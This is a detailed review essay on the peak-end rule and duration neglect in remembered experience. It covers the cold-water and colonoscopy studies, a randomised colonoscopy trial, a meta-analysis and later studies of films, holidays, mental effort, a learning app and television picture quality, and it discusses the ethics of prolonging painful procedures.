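The students in the cold-water experiment were deciding what they would go through in the next few minutes, and they had only two trials to compare. According to Ariely and Loewenstein, both conditions should make people pay more attention to duration, but most of the students still chose the longer trial. Their choice is therefore evidence against the suspicion that people only seem to accept extra pain because they misunderstand a rating scale.

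As with the 2-5-8-4 record, though, the preference for more pain doesn't show that students ignored duration. An ending about 2.7 points milder may have mattered more to a typical student than the extra half minute.

The 11 students who felt little or no easing are more informative, because they had almost nothing to gain from the long trial. A student who cared about duration should have avoided it, yet five of the 11 chose it. Even if each had only an 80% chance of picking the short trial, five or more would choose the long one only about 5% of the time. This seems like the most direct evidence of duration neglect in the experiment, but it comes from 11 people, and the researchers grouped them using the students' own ratings.

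The students chose from memory, and nobody mentioned duration until they had chosen. People behave differently when duration is part of the offer. Ariely and Loewenstein cite a 1999 study by Daniel Read and Loewenstein, who asked people how much money they would want for enduring cold-induced pain for various lengths of time. The amount depended strongly on the duration. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues likewise accept that everyone agrees duration matters once they are paying attention to it. The cold-water result is best understood as describing people who choose by how they remember an experience, without being reminded how long it lasted.

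It is harder to settle whether the students made a mistake. Kahneman et al. say they did. No student mentioned any benefit that made the extra pain worthwhile, and the researchers don't believe that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have refused it to spend another 30 seconds in slowly warming water. They didn't test this, but it is hard to disagree. Ariely and Loewenstein reply that memories can also be pleasant or painful, so it may be reasonable to accept a little more pain now for a better memory or less dread of the next time. That argument could apply to a serious operation, but it is a poor defence of choosing an extra half minute in cold water.

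A doctor could prolong a painful procedure with a milder ending so that the patient remembers it more favourably. Kahneman et al. expect that few patients would consent to this from a description, but that most who had tried both versions would choose to repeat the longer one. They leave open which preference a doctor should respect. Armitage argues that doctors who prolong the pain without saying why deny patients an informed decision, and that explaining the reason might stop the method from working.

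## The colonoscopy studies

Doctors sometimes have to cause pain, and patients who remember the pain as severe may not come back. Donald Redelmeier, a Toronto physician who had co-written the cold-water study, worked with Kahneman to find out how patients judge a painful examination. They published the results in 1996 as *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*. Their main group was 154 people having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the rectum to inspect the large intestine.

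The patients reported their pain every 60 seconds. Afterwards they rated the total pain on a 10-point scale and ranked the colonoscopy among other unpleasant experiences, such as stubbing a toe. They also said whether they would rather have another colonoscopy or a barium enema, an X-ray examination of the colon. Kahneman et al. report that the procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, with an average of 23 and a standard deviation of 13.

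| Measure | Correlation with the patient's rating of total pain |
|---|---|
| Peak | about .6 |
| End | about .4 |
| Peak-end average | .67 |
| Duration | .03 |

The last two figures come from Kahneman and colleagues, who found the same pattern in the rankings and in the choice between procedures. The separate figures for peak and end come from a blog summary by Shadmehr (2013). A correlation of .67 means the peak-end average accounted for about 45% of the variation in patients' ratings. The 94% for written discomfort records is far higher, but it probably described group averages.

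If the separate figures are right, the peak and the end were only loosely related to each other. Their combination could reach .67 only if the correlation between them was roughly .1 to .2, or at most about .5 allowing for rounding. For the aversive film clips, that correlation was .91. The colonoscopy data are therefore much better for testing whether the peak and the end each matter.

The colonoscopy studies have a different weakness, though. Their correlations compare different people, because each patient had only one colonoscopy, whereas each film viewer rated many clips. Someone who calls every twinge an 8 will probably also give a high rating afterwards, which makes any measure based on pain ratings look like a good predictor of remembered pain but doesn't do the same for duration.

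As a partial check, Redelmeier and Kahneman had an observer in the room estimate the discomfort of another 53 patients every 60 seconds. These patients reported nothing until afterwards. The peak-end average of the observer's estimates correlated at .71 with the patients' own later evaluations. A patient's habit of using high numbers can't explain this correlation, and neither can any effect of rating the pain during the procedure.

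A second group of 133 patients had lithotripsy, which uses shock waves to break up stones in the body. Shadmehr reports that their pain tended to start low and end higher, whereas colonoscopies hurt more at the beginning than at the end. The correlations for peak and end were similar in both groups, so they don't depend on whether pain rises or falls during the procedure.

It is less clear how long the pattern lasts. Kahneman et al. say the colonoscopy patients gave a second evaluation after one month, and *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same interval. Shadmehr says six months, but one month is probably right, since his summary also gets the water temperature in the cold-water experiment wrong. The difference matters because Li and colleagues cite research in which the peak and the end became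 worse predictors somewhere between three and seven weeks after an event. An evaluation at one month falls inside that window, so it is weak evidence about what patients will remember in a year.

### What the doctors and nurses judged

The attending doctor and nurse also judged each patient's overall discomfort, without seeing the patient's ratings. According to Kahneman et al., the worst and final moments dominated these judgements too, and the length of the procedure did not affect them. The doctors' ratings correlated at .67 with the patients' own. The researchers also asked the doctors whether the patient should have had more anaesthetic, and the answers correlated at only .05 with duration.

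None of these clinicians had felt the pain, so the pattern doesn't require a memory of one's own suffering. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the doctors applied the same rule as the patients. That conclusion is more secure for duration neglect than for the peak-end rule, because a doctor who averaged everything she saw would also ignore duration.

The doctors' ratings also fit poorly with Ariely and Loewenstein's idea that duration is hard to judge in isolation. That idea could easily be true for a patient having her first colonoscopy, but a doctor who performs them regularly knows that 50 minutes is long. Ariely and Loewenstein's point about ambiguous questions still applies, since the doctors too may have been rating intensity.

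People do seem to count duration when they see the whole procedure at once, which fits what Liersch and McKenzie found with bar charts. Kahneman and colleagues print graphs of two patients' pain and say that most observers think Patient B had the worse time. But Patient A remembered the procedure as worse than Patient B did, as the peak-end rule predicts, because hers ended at a much higher level of pain. Unlike the observers, the doctors had no graph and watched the pain unfold minute by minute.

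### What the trial added to the procedure

In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) report a randomised trial of whether the ending itself changes what patients remember, run with 682 outpatients at a Toronto hospital in 1994 and 1995. They randomised because patients whose colonoscopies end mildly may differ from the others in other ways. For example, their doctors might be gentler throughout.

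The researchers hoped that a better memory would bring more patients back for later examinations. Other studies had given them some reason to expect this. About 20% of women who refused a mammogram gave the pain of an earlier one as their only reason, and almost 10% of people who avoided the dentist mentioned discomfort during past treatment.

The 337 patients in the extended group had the usual colonoscopy, except that the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. This was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before. The staff stayed in position and behaved as usual, and nobody told the patients which group they were in. The doctors didn't know either until someone opened a sealed envelope at the last stage of the examination, so they couldn't have treated the two groups differently before then.

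Patients moved a marker on a screen to rate their pain from 0 to 10, with a prompt every minute. Once the sedatives had worn off, they marked their total discomfort on a 10-centimetre line and ranked the colonoscopy among eight unpleasant experiences.

| | Standard | Extended | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain in the first 3 minutes | 3.7 | 3.4 | above .10 |
| Pain in the middle 3 minutes | 3.8 | 3.6 | above .10 |
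| Peak pain | 8.1 | 8.0 | above .10 |
| Pain in the final 3 minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 | below .001 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 | above .10 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 | above .20 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 | .006 |
| Rank (8 = worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 | .002 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% | above .20 |

On average, patients in the extended group remembered the examination as half a point less unpleasant. The published means and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9 for the difference. In the extended group, 8.3% ranked colonoscopy as the worst of the eight experiences, compared with 14.0% in the other group (P = .018). These effects are modest. Half a point is about a fifth of a standard deviation, so it would be hard to tell which group a patient was in from how much discomfort she remembered.

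But the evidence that the added ending *caused* the improvement is good, and much better than the evidence in the 1996 study. A small part of the improvement may be luck, because the extended group had slightly less pain at the start, before the doctors opened any envelopes. The improvement stayed the same size when Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for demographics, prior experience and anaesthetic.

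The trial can't show which part of the ending helped, because patients in the extended group got both a milder final stretch and a little time to recover before anyone moved them. Kahneman et al. had suggested in 1993 that relief might improve a memory more if it comes in the same setting as the pain.

### Was it the peak and the end, or the average?

The researchers did nothing to change the peak pain, which was almost the same in both groups, so the randomised comparison provides no evidence about how much the peak matters. The only evidence on that comes from correlations across patients, and they don't favour the peak-end rule.

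| Measure of pain during the procedure | Correlation with remembered discomfort | Correlation with rank |
|---|---|---|
| Average | .56 | .33 |
| Peak | .44 | .26 |
| Middle 3 minutes | .40 | .24 |
| Final 3 minutes | .33 | .22 |
| First 3 minutes | .32 | .19 |
| Duration | .10 | .09 |

Average pain predicted memory best. Pain in the final minutes predicted it only slightly better than pain in the first three minutes, which is surprising if people give the ending special weight.

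Combining the peak and the end might close the gap, but probably not completely. If $\rho$ (rho) is the correlation between peak pain and final pain, and the two vary by similar amounts, the correlation between their average and remembered discomfort is

$$r = \frac{0.44 + 0.33}{\sqrt{2(1 + \rho)}}$$

This gives .54 if peak and final pain were unrelated, and .50 if their correlation was .2. The peak-end average could have beaten .56 only if patients with worse peaks tended to have milder endings. So in the larger of the two colonoscopy studies, a plain average did at least as well as the peak-end rule, which the study was designed to apply.

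The comparison between the groups fits the rule better. The peak-end average fell by 0.45, from 5.3 to 4.85, and remembered discomfort fell by 0.5. Average pain fell by only 0.2. Given how closely remembered discomfort followed average pain across patients, a drop that small should have lowered remembered discomfort by about 0.15 points. That is just inside the confidence interval, so average pain can't be ruled out as the explanation, but the result fits better if the ending has some extra weight.

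The trial is also a poor test of the effect of lengthening a procedure, because the extended group's colonoscopies lasted only 0.8 minutes longer on average. Multiplying average pain by average duration even gives a slightly lower total for the extended group (about 97 against 99), because that group happened to have an easier start. Remembering a colonoscopy as better because a mildly uncomfortable minute was added still violates temporal monotonicity, but the extra suffering was very small.

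The differences *between* patients are much better evidence of duration neglect. Both average pain and duration had standard deviations of a bit more than half their means, and the two were unrelated (r = .01). The total therefore depended about equally on each. If patients had remembered the total perfectly, their ratings would have had a correlation of roughly .65 with average pain and about the same with duration. The actual figures were .56 and .10. Most patients had received sedatives, which might have blurred their sense of time, but the correlation with duration was .01 among those who had received none. (They were only about 75 people, so that figure is imprecise.)

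### Did more patients come back?

The researchers designed the trial mainly to find out whether more patients would return. They used billing records to follow everyone for a median of 5.3 years, and found that 53% of the extended group and 48% of the standard group had another colonoscopy. The odds of returning were 18% higher in the extended group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13% lower to 59% higher, so the result was inconclusive.

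The result looked better after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for three other predictors of returning: a previous colonoscopy, the reason for the examination and an abnormal finding. The odds of returning were then 41% higher in the extended group, with a confidence interval from 2% to 96% (P = .038). The adjustment is reasonable, because by chance more people in the standard group had a medical reason to return. For example, 47% of them had had a colonoscopy before, compared with 41% of the extended group. But the researchers used the trial's own data to choose which factors to include, and a P-value of .038 is close enough to .05 that a different choice might have made the result non-significant.

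Armitage writes that return rates were significantly higher after the longer procedure, without mentioning that this was true only after adjustment.

The benefit appeared only among the 426 patients who had at most one of the three reasons to return. In that group, 43% came back after the extended procedure and 32% after the standard one (P = .023), or one more returning patient for every nine given the extended procedure. Among the other 256, the figures were 72% and 71%. This makes sense if people with a strong medical reason come back however they remember the last procedure.

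However, the changes in memory don't match the changes in return rates well. Remembered discomfort improved by 0.8 points in the group whose return rate didn't change, and by 0.5 in the group whose rate rose. Patients with worse memories of the procedure did generally return less often. 45% of those who ranked colonoscopy as the worst experience came back, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. But some of the patients with worse memories may have had a more painful examination or already disliked medical procedures, so this doesn't prove that improving a memory changes behaviour.

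Returning for another colonoscopy is also a crude measure of willingness, because some patients didn't need one, and Redelmeier and colleagues don't know what each patient's doctor advised. A small effect on behaviour is plausible, but the trial was too small to measure its size.

### Should doctors prolong a painful procedure?

The case for doing it depends largely on that uncertain effect. Colonoscopy can catch cancer early, so a patient who stays away because of a bad memory may avoid a few hours of unpleasantness but come to much greater harm. Armitage adds that early treatment is usually cheaper, which frees money for other patients, and that the groups who now attend least would gain most. A minute or two of mild discomfort seems minor by comparison. A less unpleasant memory is also worth something to the patient, even if she never needs another examination.

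Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, suggests why many people still feel uneasy. He argues that pain is bad in itself, wherever it comes in an episode and whoever feels it, so there should be as little of it as possible. He thinks pleasure is different. If someone would rather a concert stopped right after the best piece, most of us would let her have the shorter concert, because how much her enjoyment matters depends on how much she values it. Broome admits that this distinction probably can't be worked out coherently.

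Even if he is right about pain, it doesn't follow that doctors should always stop as soon as they can. Dreading the next colonoscopy is also unpleasant, and an undetected cancer can cause far more pain than leaving the instrument in place a little longer. Someone who wanted to minimise total pain would have to consider how many more patients return for another colonoscopy when the procedure is extended. Beardman (2000), in *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain*, rejects Broome's explanation and doubts the intuition behind it. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments pose no serious dilemma for doctors.

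Armitage's objection about consent is harder to answer. Doctors don't have to explain every detail, but he thinks they should explain whatever a patient would probably consider significant, and extra pain with no immediate medical benefit surely qualifies. He also denies that a secret extension is a "nudge", which steers people while leaving them free to choose, because a patient can't refuse extra minutes she doesn't know about. A doctor also can't weigh the harm properly without asking her, since patients will differ in how much they mind.

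Armitage is less convincing on the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits an act with a foreseen bad effect, provided that the person doing it doesn't intend that effect as an end or as a means. He says that the doctor intends the added pain as a means to the better memory. But the last few minutes are supposed to help because they are mild, and the plan should work even better if resting the instrument caused no pain at all. He has a stronger case on the doctrine's requirement that there be no other way to get the benefit, since doctors could, for example, reduce the pain at its peak or encourage people to attend in other ways.

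The obvious compromise is to describe the slower finish beforehand and let the patient decline it. Armitage worries that this would weaken the effect, as can happen with a placebo. The 2003 trial can't settle the question because none of its patients knew whether the doctor had extended their procedure. A new trial could settle it by explaining the slower finish to half of the patients who receive it.

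## The 2022 meta-analysis and the experiences that fit the rule badly

In the 2003 colonoscopy trial, a patient's average pain predicted her memory of the procedure at least as well as its peak and end did. Research on other experiences gives a similar result. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Balca Alaybek and seven colleagues pooled 174 effect sizes from studies of retrospective evaluation. They found a correlation of .581 (95% confidence interval .487 to .661) between the peak and end of an experience and how people later judged it. This is a large effect for psychology, though it means the peak and end account for only about a third of the variation in people's judgements.

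The peak and end were better predictors of judgements than the beginning, the least intense moment (the *trough*), the trend from start to finish or the amount of variation. Duration predicted essentially nothing. Alaybek and colleagues report that the peak-end effect was robust across the boundary conditions they examined.

However, the plain average of all the moments predicted people's judgements roughly as well as the peak and end did. These correlations therefore can't show whether people use only those two moments or average all of them.

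The comparison with the beginning also slightly favours the peak-end score, because that score combines two moments and the beginning is only one. Two imperfect measurements together usually predict better than either does alone.

### Why the peak, the end and the average rise together

Suppose five dental patients each rate four moments of a visit, and each later judges the whole visit by the exact mean of her own ratings, so none of them uses the peak-end rule.

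| Patient | Moment ratings | Mean (her later answer) | Peak | End | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 1 | 1.75 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2, 3, 5, 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| C | 2, 5, 6, 4 | 4.25 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 4, 5, 8, 5 | 5.5 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| E | 6, 8, 9, 6 | 7.25 | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |

The peak-end average correlates at .99 with these answers, and the end alone at .98. Both correlations are high because patient E hurts more than patient A from start to finish (or uses higher numbers for the same pain), so every summary of her ratings is higher.

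Feelings also tend to persist from one moment to the next, which has a similar effect within a single person's ratings. *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* (Lim, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2008 analysis in which Cojuharenco and Ryvkin showed that the peak-end rule and simple averaging coincide when people differ from one another and feelings persist.

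Li and colleagues' survey of 324 outpatients at a hospital for traditional Chinese medicine shows how little such correlations can settle. Trust in the doctor correlated at .861 with ratings of the end of the visit, .839 with ratings of its general course and .830 with ratings of its high points. The ending had the highest correlation, but the differences are tiny. The patients rated everything in one sitting, so a patient who liked her doctor could easily have given high marks throughout.

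An experimenter who controls the moments can tell the rules apart. For example, visits rated 3, 6, 2, 5 and 3, 6, 5, 2 both start at 3, peak at 6 and have a mean of 4, so if the same patient judges them differently, the order of the last two moments must be the reason. To test the peak, the experimenter could compare 4, 4, 4, 4 with 4, 7, 1, 4, which have the same beginning, mean and end. Because each patient experiences both visits, it doesn't matter that some patients give higher numbers than others.

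The written discomfort records and the cold-water experiment both changed the ending, but neither changed the peak while holding everything else constant.

### A virtual-reality film with good and bad moments

Most early experiments used episodes that were pleasant throughout or unpleasant throughout. In *From Experience to Memory* (2019), Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues wanted something closer to ordinary life, so they showed 40 students a virtual-reality film with a plot. The viewer is an android that two scientists have just brought to life. The scientists are delighted at first, but then one reveals that he wants the android's body for his dead mother's mind. He kills his colleague and unplugs the viewer.

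Each student retold the film in as much detail as possible, then rated how she had felt overall, from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive), and how calm or aroused she had felt. The experimenter split her retelling into parts (11 on average) wherever she used a phrase like "and then", and the student rated each part on the same two scales. About a week later, she came back and gave new overall ratings.

The table shows how much of the variation in the overall ratings each summary of the parts explained.

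| Summary of the parts | Pleasantness, same day | Pleasantness, a week later | Arousal, same day | Arousal, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 29.3% | 46.2% | 47.2% | 44.3% |
| Peak | 41.9% | 24.2% | 21.6% | 43.6% |
| End | not significant | not significant | 24.2% | 34.7% |
| Peak-end average | not significant | 29.1% | 26.5% | 44.2% |

The average was the best predictor in three of the four columns, though only narrowly in the last. Strijbosch and colleagues conclude that the peak-end rule doesn't extend to rich, varied experiences. They suggest that these experiences have too many important moments for two to represent the rest, or that the rule fails when an episode has both high and low points.

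The study is weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests. For pleasantness, the researchers defined the peak as the most positive part, but the usual definition is the most intense moment, good or bad. The typical student's best part scored 7.3 and her worst 2.4, with neutral at 5, so the worst part was slightly more intense. Under the usual definition, the peak would have been the murder or something like it for many students. The researchers did test the worst part separately, and it didn't predict overall pleasantness, but they had no measure that used whichever extreme was stronger for each student.

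Retelling the whole film just before judging it may also have encouraged averaging, because it reminded students of scenes they might otherwise have left out. With 40 students, the gap between 46% and 29% could also be partly due to chance.

The average in this study gives every part of the film equal weight, whether the part lasted one second or six minutes. A student who judged the film this way would still be neglecting duration. So the result is evidence against the special role of the peak and end, but not evidence that people add up their feelings over time.

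### Days, holidays and long delays

The rule predicts judgments of whole days less well. Li and colleagues describe a study by Talya Miron-Shatz in which people in three national samples reconstructed a day episode by episode. Their average feeling, weighted by the length of each episode, best predicted how they judged the day. People largely ignored the end of the day and considered the peaks mainly when comparing one day with another.

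This makes sense because most days end with getting ready for bed, which people rarely have in mind when they call a day good or bad. A colonoscopy or a film, by contrast, has an ending that everyone recognises. Similarly, in Fredrickson's earlier experiment with strangers, the last conversation mattered more to people who thought it really was the last.

The results for holidays are similar. Simon Kemp and colleagues studied trips of 2 to 16 days and found that the average over 24-hour periods best predicted how happy people remembered being, both immediately and a month later. Scharbert and colleagues (2025), in the *European Journal of Personality*, report that peak and end effects on judgements of well-being depend on whether the "peak" is a passing state, a day or a whole week, and on whether the question is global or more specific. Researchers studying anything longer than a film therefore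 have to decide how long a "moment" lasts, and their decision can change the result.

Meals don't fit the rule well either. Elizabeth Rode and colleagues found clear duration neglect for meals, but minimal effects of the peak or the end.

Long delays may weaken the rule further. The main evidence is a 2013 study of holidays by Geng and colleagues, which found that the peak and end predicted people's evaluations one day and three weeks after the holiday, but not seven weeks after. Li and colleagues explain that evaluations made after a long interval rely more on general knowledge about the event than on remembered details. For example, someone may forget her last evening in Rome but still know that she likes Rome.

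Strijbosch and colleagues think their own results show the same decline after only a week, but the table above gives this at best mixed support. For pleasantness, the share that the peak explained fell from 41.9% to 24.2%. But the peak-end average went from a non-significant result to 29.1%, and for arousal the peak's share doubled. The main support for a decline is therefore one study of holidays, which is too little evidence to treat "three to seven weeks" as a general limit on the rule.

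Delay could affect beginnings and endings differently. In *First impressions or good endings*, Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024) report that people's preference between the two depends on when they are asked.

### Do endings count for more just because they come last?

Tully and Meyvis (2016), in *Questioning the end effect*, argue that the final part of an episode doesn't get extra weight in people's judgements merely because of its position. They reproduced results that look like an end effect, but found evidence that other processes caused them.

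An ending can matter for other reasons. A milder ending can also lower the average, as it did with the 2-5-8-4 record. An ending can bring relief or reveal how a story turns out. These endings matter because of what happens in them, and the same events might matter just as much elsewhere in the episode.

Research on studying and tests gives this argument some support. *Mental effort and discomfort* (Hsu, Propp and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which Bridgid Finn asked people to learn a short list of difficult English-Spanish word pairs and a longer list with the same number of equally difficult pairs, followed by some easier ones. People preferred to repeat the longer list and remembered it as less difficult, even though they did worse on it. This resembles the cold-water result. But when Finn and David Miele later varied where the easy questions came in maths tests, people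 liked tests with an easy beginning just as much as tests with an easy ending, and liked both more than tests with the easy questions in the middle.

If an easy start works as well as an easy finish, the ending isn't uniquely important. The meta-analysis favours the peak and end over the beginning, but it can't show whether the final moment carries extra weight simply because it comes last. An engineer predicting how people will judge an episode may not care much about the distinction when the ending brings relief, since that affects their judgement either way. The distinction matters when the ending is unremarkable, because Tully and Meyvis's view implies that such an ending should count about as much as any other stretch, while the peak-end rule still gives it half the weight.

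### Mental effort

Hsu and colleagues ran a larger study whose results fit the rule better. They gave 401 participants, recruited from a Canadian university, a tiring task in which a new number appeared every five seconds and they had to add it to the previous one. The task lasted five to nine blocks, assigned at random, and each block took a little over a minute. The first and last blocks were always of medium difficulty, and the one hard block and the one easy block always fell between them.

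After each block, participants rated their current effort and discomfort from 1 to 7. After the task, they spent three to six minutes on a questionnaire and then rated the total effort and discomfort.

| Summary of the ratings during the task | Correlation with remembered discomfort | Correlation with remembered effort |
|---|---|---|
| Average | .86 | .77 |
| Peak | .84 | .71 |
| End | .76 | .66 |
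| Sum over time | .72 | .58 |
| Duration | −.03 | −.03 |

Together, the peak and end explained 73% of the variation in remembered discomfort and 58% in remembered effort. Hsu and colleagues present this as extending the peak-end findings to mental work. But the average alone explained just as much, since squaring its correlations gives about 74% and 59%.

They also checked what each predictor added to the other. For discomfort, adding the average to the peak and end explained another 3.8% of the variation, while adding the peak and end to the average explained another 2.4%. For effort, the figures were 3.4% and 3%. With 401 people, these additions are statistically reliable, so neither predictor is completely redundant. But the additions are so small and so similar in size that the study gives little reason to prefer one rule over the other.

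It is better evidence for duration neglect. Participants were randomly assigned to work for different lengths of time, and the question explicitly asked for the total, yet people who did nine blocks remembered no more discomfort than people who did five. But participants who had done only one version may not have known whether it was long, and the scale stopped at 7.

Of the two discomfort measures, only discomfort at the end helped to predict how willing participants said they were to do another such task straight away. But peak and end discomfort together explained only 5% of the variation in their answers, and how well participants thought they had performed explained another 8%.

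### A word-learning app

The clearest recent support for the rule comes from a much smaller pair of experiments. Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, asked 32 Chinese students to learn either four or eight English words in a commercial phone app, which then showed a page congratulating them on finishing and a page for checking in. Immediately afterwards, the students watched a recording of their screen and rated how each page had made them feel, then rated the whole task.

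The longer task took 115 seconds on average, and the shorter one 61. Their overall ratings were 6.69 and 7.00 out of 9, a difference that could easily be chance. The overall ratings correlated at .761 with the peak-end average but only .314 with the mean of all the pages. The difference between these correlations was statistically significant (*p* = .002), which is rare in this literature. The peak-end average and the mean clearly differed in this task, perhaps because most of the pages were routine and the final ones offered a reward. But the students gave the overall rating just after rating every page, and there were only 32 of them.

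In the second experiment, Xie and Li used brighter colours and a cute character to redesign the completion page, the check-in page, both or neither, and assigned 14 students to each version. They had chosen the completion page as the likely peak because six of the 16 students in the earlier eight-word group had named it as their peak. Each redesign alone raised the overall rating by about a point on a scale from −4 to 4, but doing both added little more.

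Xie and Li suggest that the ratings may have hit a ceiling, or that people can absorb only so many pleasant cues. The peak-end rule may supply part of the explanation. On average, students rated the completion page 2.06 before the redesign and 3.35 after it, and the check-in page 1.68 and 2.82. When only the check-in page is redesigned, it overtakes the completion page and becomes the peak *as well as* the end. If no other page scored higher, the rule predicts the following overall ratings:

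| Redesigned page | Peak-end average | Plain average of the two pages | Actual overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.60 |
| Completion only | 2.51 | 2.51 | 2.60 |
| Check-in only | 2.82 | 2.44 | 2.69 |
| Both | 3.09 | 3.09 | 2.87 |

The peak-end rule predicts a little under half of the shortfall that Xie and Li found when they combined the redesigns, and the plain average predicts none of it. This is a rough calculation from group averages, and with 14 people per group the ratings are too noisy to decide between the two predictions. It does show that the benefits of two improvements can overlap under the peak-end rule even without a ceiling effect.

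### Fading memory as a rival explanation

Lim and colleagues asked how much of a sequence people can still hold in mind, rather than which moments they pick out. In their study, 66 heterosexual men in South Korea rated the attractiveness of 500 pictures of women twice, a week apart. On a later day, each man saw sequences of four or seven of these pictures, with each picture shown for 1.3 seconds, and rated his overall satisfaction with each sequence.

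This design avoids two of the problems above. The moment ratings came from different days, so rating the moments couldn't influence the overall judgement. Each man also judged many sequences, with the best picture early, late or in the middle, so differences between people matter less.

With four pictures, the plain average predicted the men's ratings best, followed by the peak-end average, the peak and the end. The plain average was the best predictor in every type of sequence the researchers tried. But the peak and end still had some predictive power, which suggested that the men were doing more than averaging.

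The researchers then looked for a model that would also work for long sequences. In another task, the men saw 100 pictures and rated the whole sequence so far after every 8 to 13 pictures. Nobody can hold 100 pictures in mind, so one model counted only those within a recent window. This improved the predictions, but it gave no weight to a striking picture from before the window. In a second model, every picture's weight faded gradually, as in the discounted sum, but the rate depended on how much the man liked the picture. A combination of the two models did best.

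Suppose, for illustration, that four pictures score 8, 3, 4 and 5. An ordinary picture keeps 70% of its weight each time a new one appears, but the striking first picture keeps 95%. The final weights are about 0.86, 0.49, 0.7 and 1, which gives a weighted average of

$$\frac{0.86 \times 8 + 0.49 \times 3 + 0.7 \times 4 + 1 \times 5}{0.86 + 0.49 + 0.7 + 1} \approx 5.3$$

The peak matters here because it is still in memory, and the end matters because it has had no time to fade, but the person never singles out either. The result would be 4.7 if the first picture faded as fast as the others, and 5, the plain average, if nothing faded.

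This idea is appealing because it explains why some experiments find the peak-end pattern and others find averaging. It predicts averaging when people can easily keep the whole episode in mind. Lim and colleagues cite an experiment by Thomas Langer and colleagues in which the peak-end bias disappeared when nothing distracted people from the sequence. In *Retrospective Evaluations of Sequences*, Aldrovandi, Poirier and colleagues also found that a negative word's effect on people's ratings of a word list depended on where the word appeared and how easily they could retrieve it. In Lim and colleagues' own data, how quickly pictures faded for each man was related to his working memory, meaning how well he could keep the pictures in mind for a few seconds.

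One of their results fits less well with the combined model's account of memory. After each four-picture sequence, the men had to say where a particular picture had appeared, and their accuracy ranged from 55% to 95%. Many of them struggled to remember the order of even four pictures, yet the plain average still did better than the peak-end rule. Perhaps they forgot the order but kept a fair impression of each picture, or updated a running impression as they watched. The combined model is also more flexible than the simple rules, so it would fit the data somewhat better even if it were wrong about memory. The results may also not apply to experiences as different as a painful colonoscopy, since the men were rating a mild liking for photographs.

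### When the rule is strong and when it is weak

The meta-analysis found that the peak-end effect was robust across conditions, and the exceptions conflict with this less than they seem to. The peak and end can predict judgements well in almost all cases simply because they correlate with the average. The exceptions are mostly about whether the peak and end predict judgements better than the average does, which depends on the episode and on how people judge it.

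| Condition | Better for the peak-end rule | Worse for it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings | Intense, and all good or all bad | Mild, or a mixture of good and bad | Suggestive. The studies differ in many other ways. |
| Boundaries | A short episode with a recognisable ending | A whole day or a holiday | Fairly good. Separate field studies agree. |
| Delay | Up to about three weeks | Seven weeks or more | Weak. It rests mainly on one study of holidays. |
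| Memory | A sequence too long or distracting to keep in mind | A few moments, or all of them in view at once | Moderate. The four-picture task is an awkward case. |
| Question | One overall rating of a single episode | A price or a comparison, which makes length matter more | Good for duration, thin for the peak and end. |

The first row follows Li and colleagues, who expect the rule's advantage over averaging to be larger when feelings are stronger and when the episode divides more clearly into parts. They also note that the evidence is thinner for pleasant episodes than for unpleasant ones, perhaps because pain more often has a sharp worst moment and a definite end. The word-learning app is a counterexample on intensity, because the rule did well even though the task was brief and mildly pleasant. But the app had distinct pages and an obvious finish, so clear boundaries may matter more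 than strong feelings.

A few studies varied a single condition, such as distraction or delay, but the evidence on feelings and boundaries comes mostly from comparing experiences that differ in several ways at once. Painful medical procedures are intense, end clearly and are usually rated within the hour, while holidays differ from them in all three ways. A short clip with a sharp worst moment and an obvious ending meets several of the conditions in the table that favour the rule, but a viewer who can replay it, or keep all of it in mind, has much less need to rely on the peak and the end.

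## Television pictures, coin sequences and paid allocators: judging what one only watches

A person who compares two clips of a robot doesn't experience what happens in them. Most of the evidence so far comes from people judging their own pain, pleasure or effort, and some reasons for caring about an ending apply only to the person who had the experience. For example, a patient feels relief when the pain eases and has to live with the memory afterwards. The doctors and nurses in the colonoscopy study had neither reason and still gave duration little weight, as did the readers of written discomfort records. But they were all judging how somebody else felt, which isn't quite the same as judging how well somebody did.

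Nobody can correct a dental patient's rating of how painful the drilling was, but a judge who estimates a salesperson's total from weekly revenue figures can be wrong, and an experimenter can pay her for accuracy. The judge also has a better reason than most patients to give the ending more weight, because recent performance may be the best guide to future performance.

### Faults in television pictures

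Broadcast engineers came across recency while testing picture quality. Digital television compresses its pictures, and a scene with a lot of motion can overload the system, so the picture worsens for a while and then recovers. The standard tests used ten-second clips. Aldridge, Davidoff and colleagues (1995) point out in *Recency effect in the subjective assessment of digitally-coded television pictures* that such tests can't easily deal with quality that varies over time.

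Aldridge also tested 30-second clips. Moving the same faults from the first ten seconds to the last ten typically changed viewers' ratings by about half a point on a five-point scale, although the total amount of distortion stayed the same. Half a point is an eighth of the scale's range and could easily decide which of two similar clips a viewer prefers.

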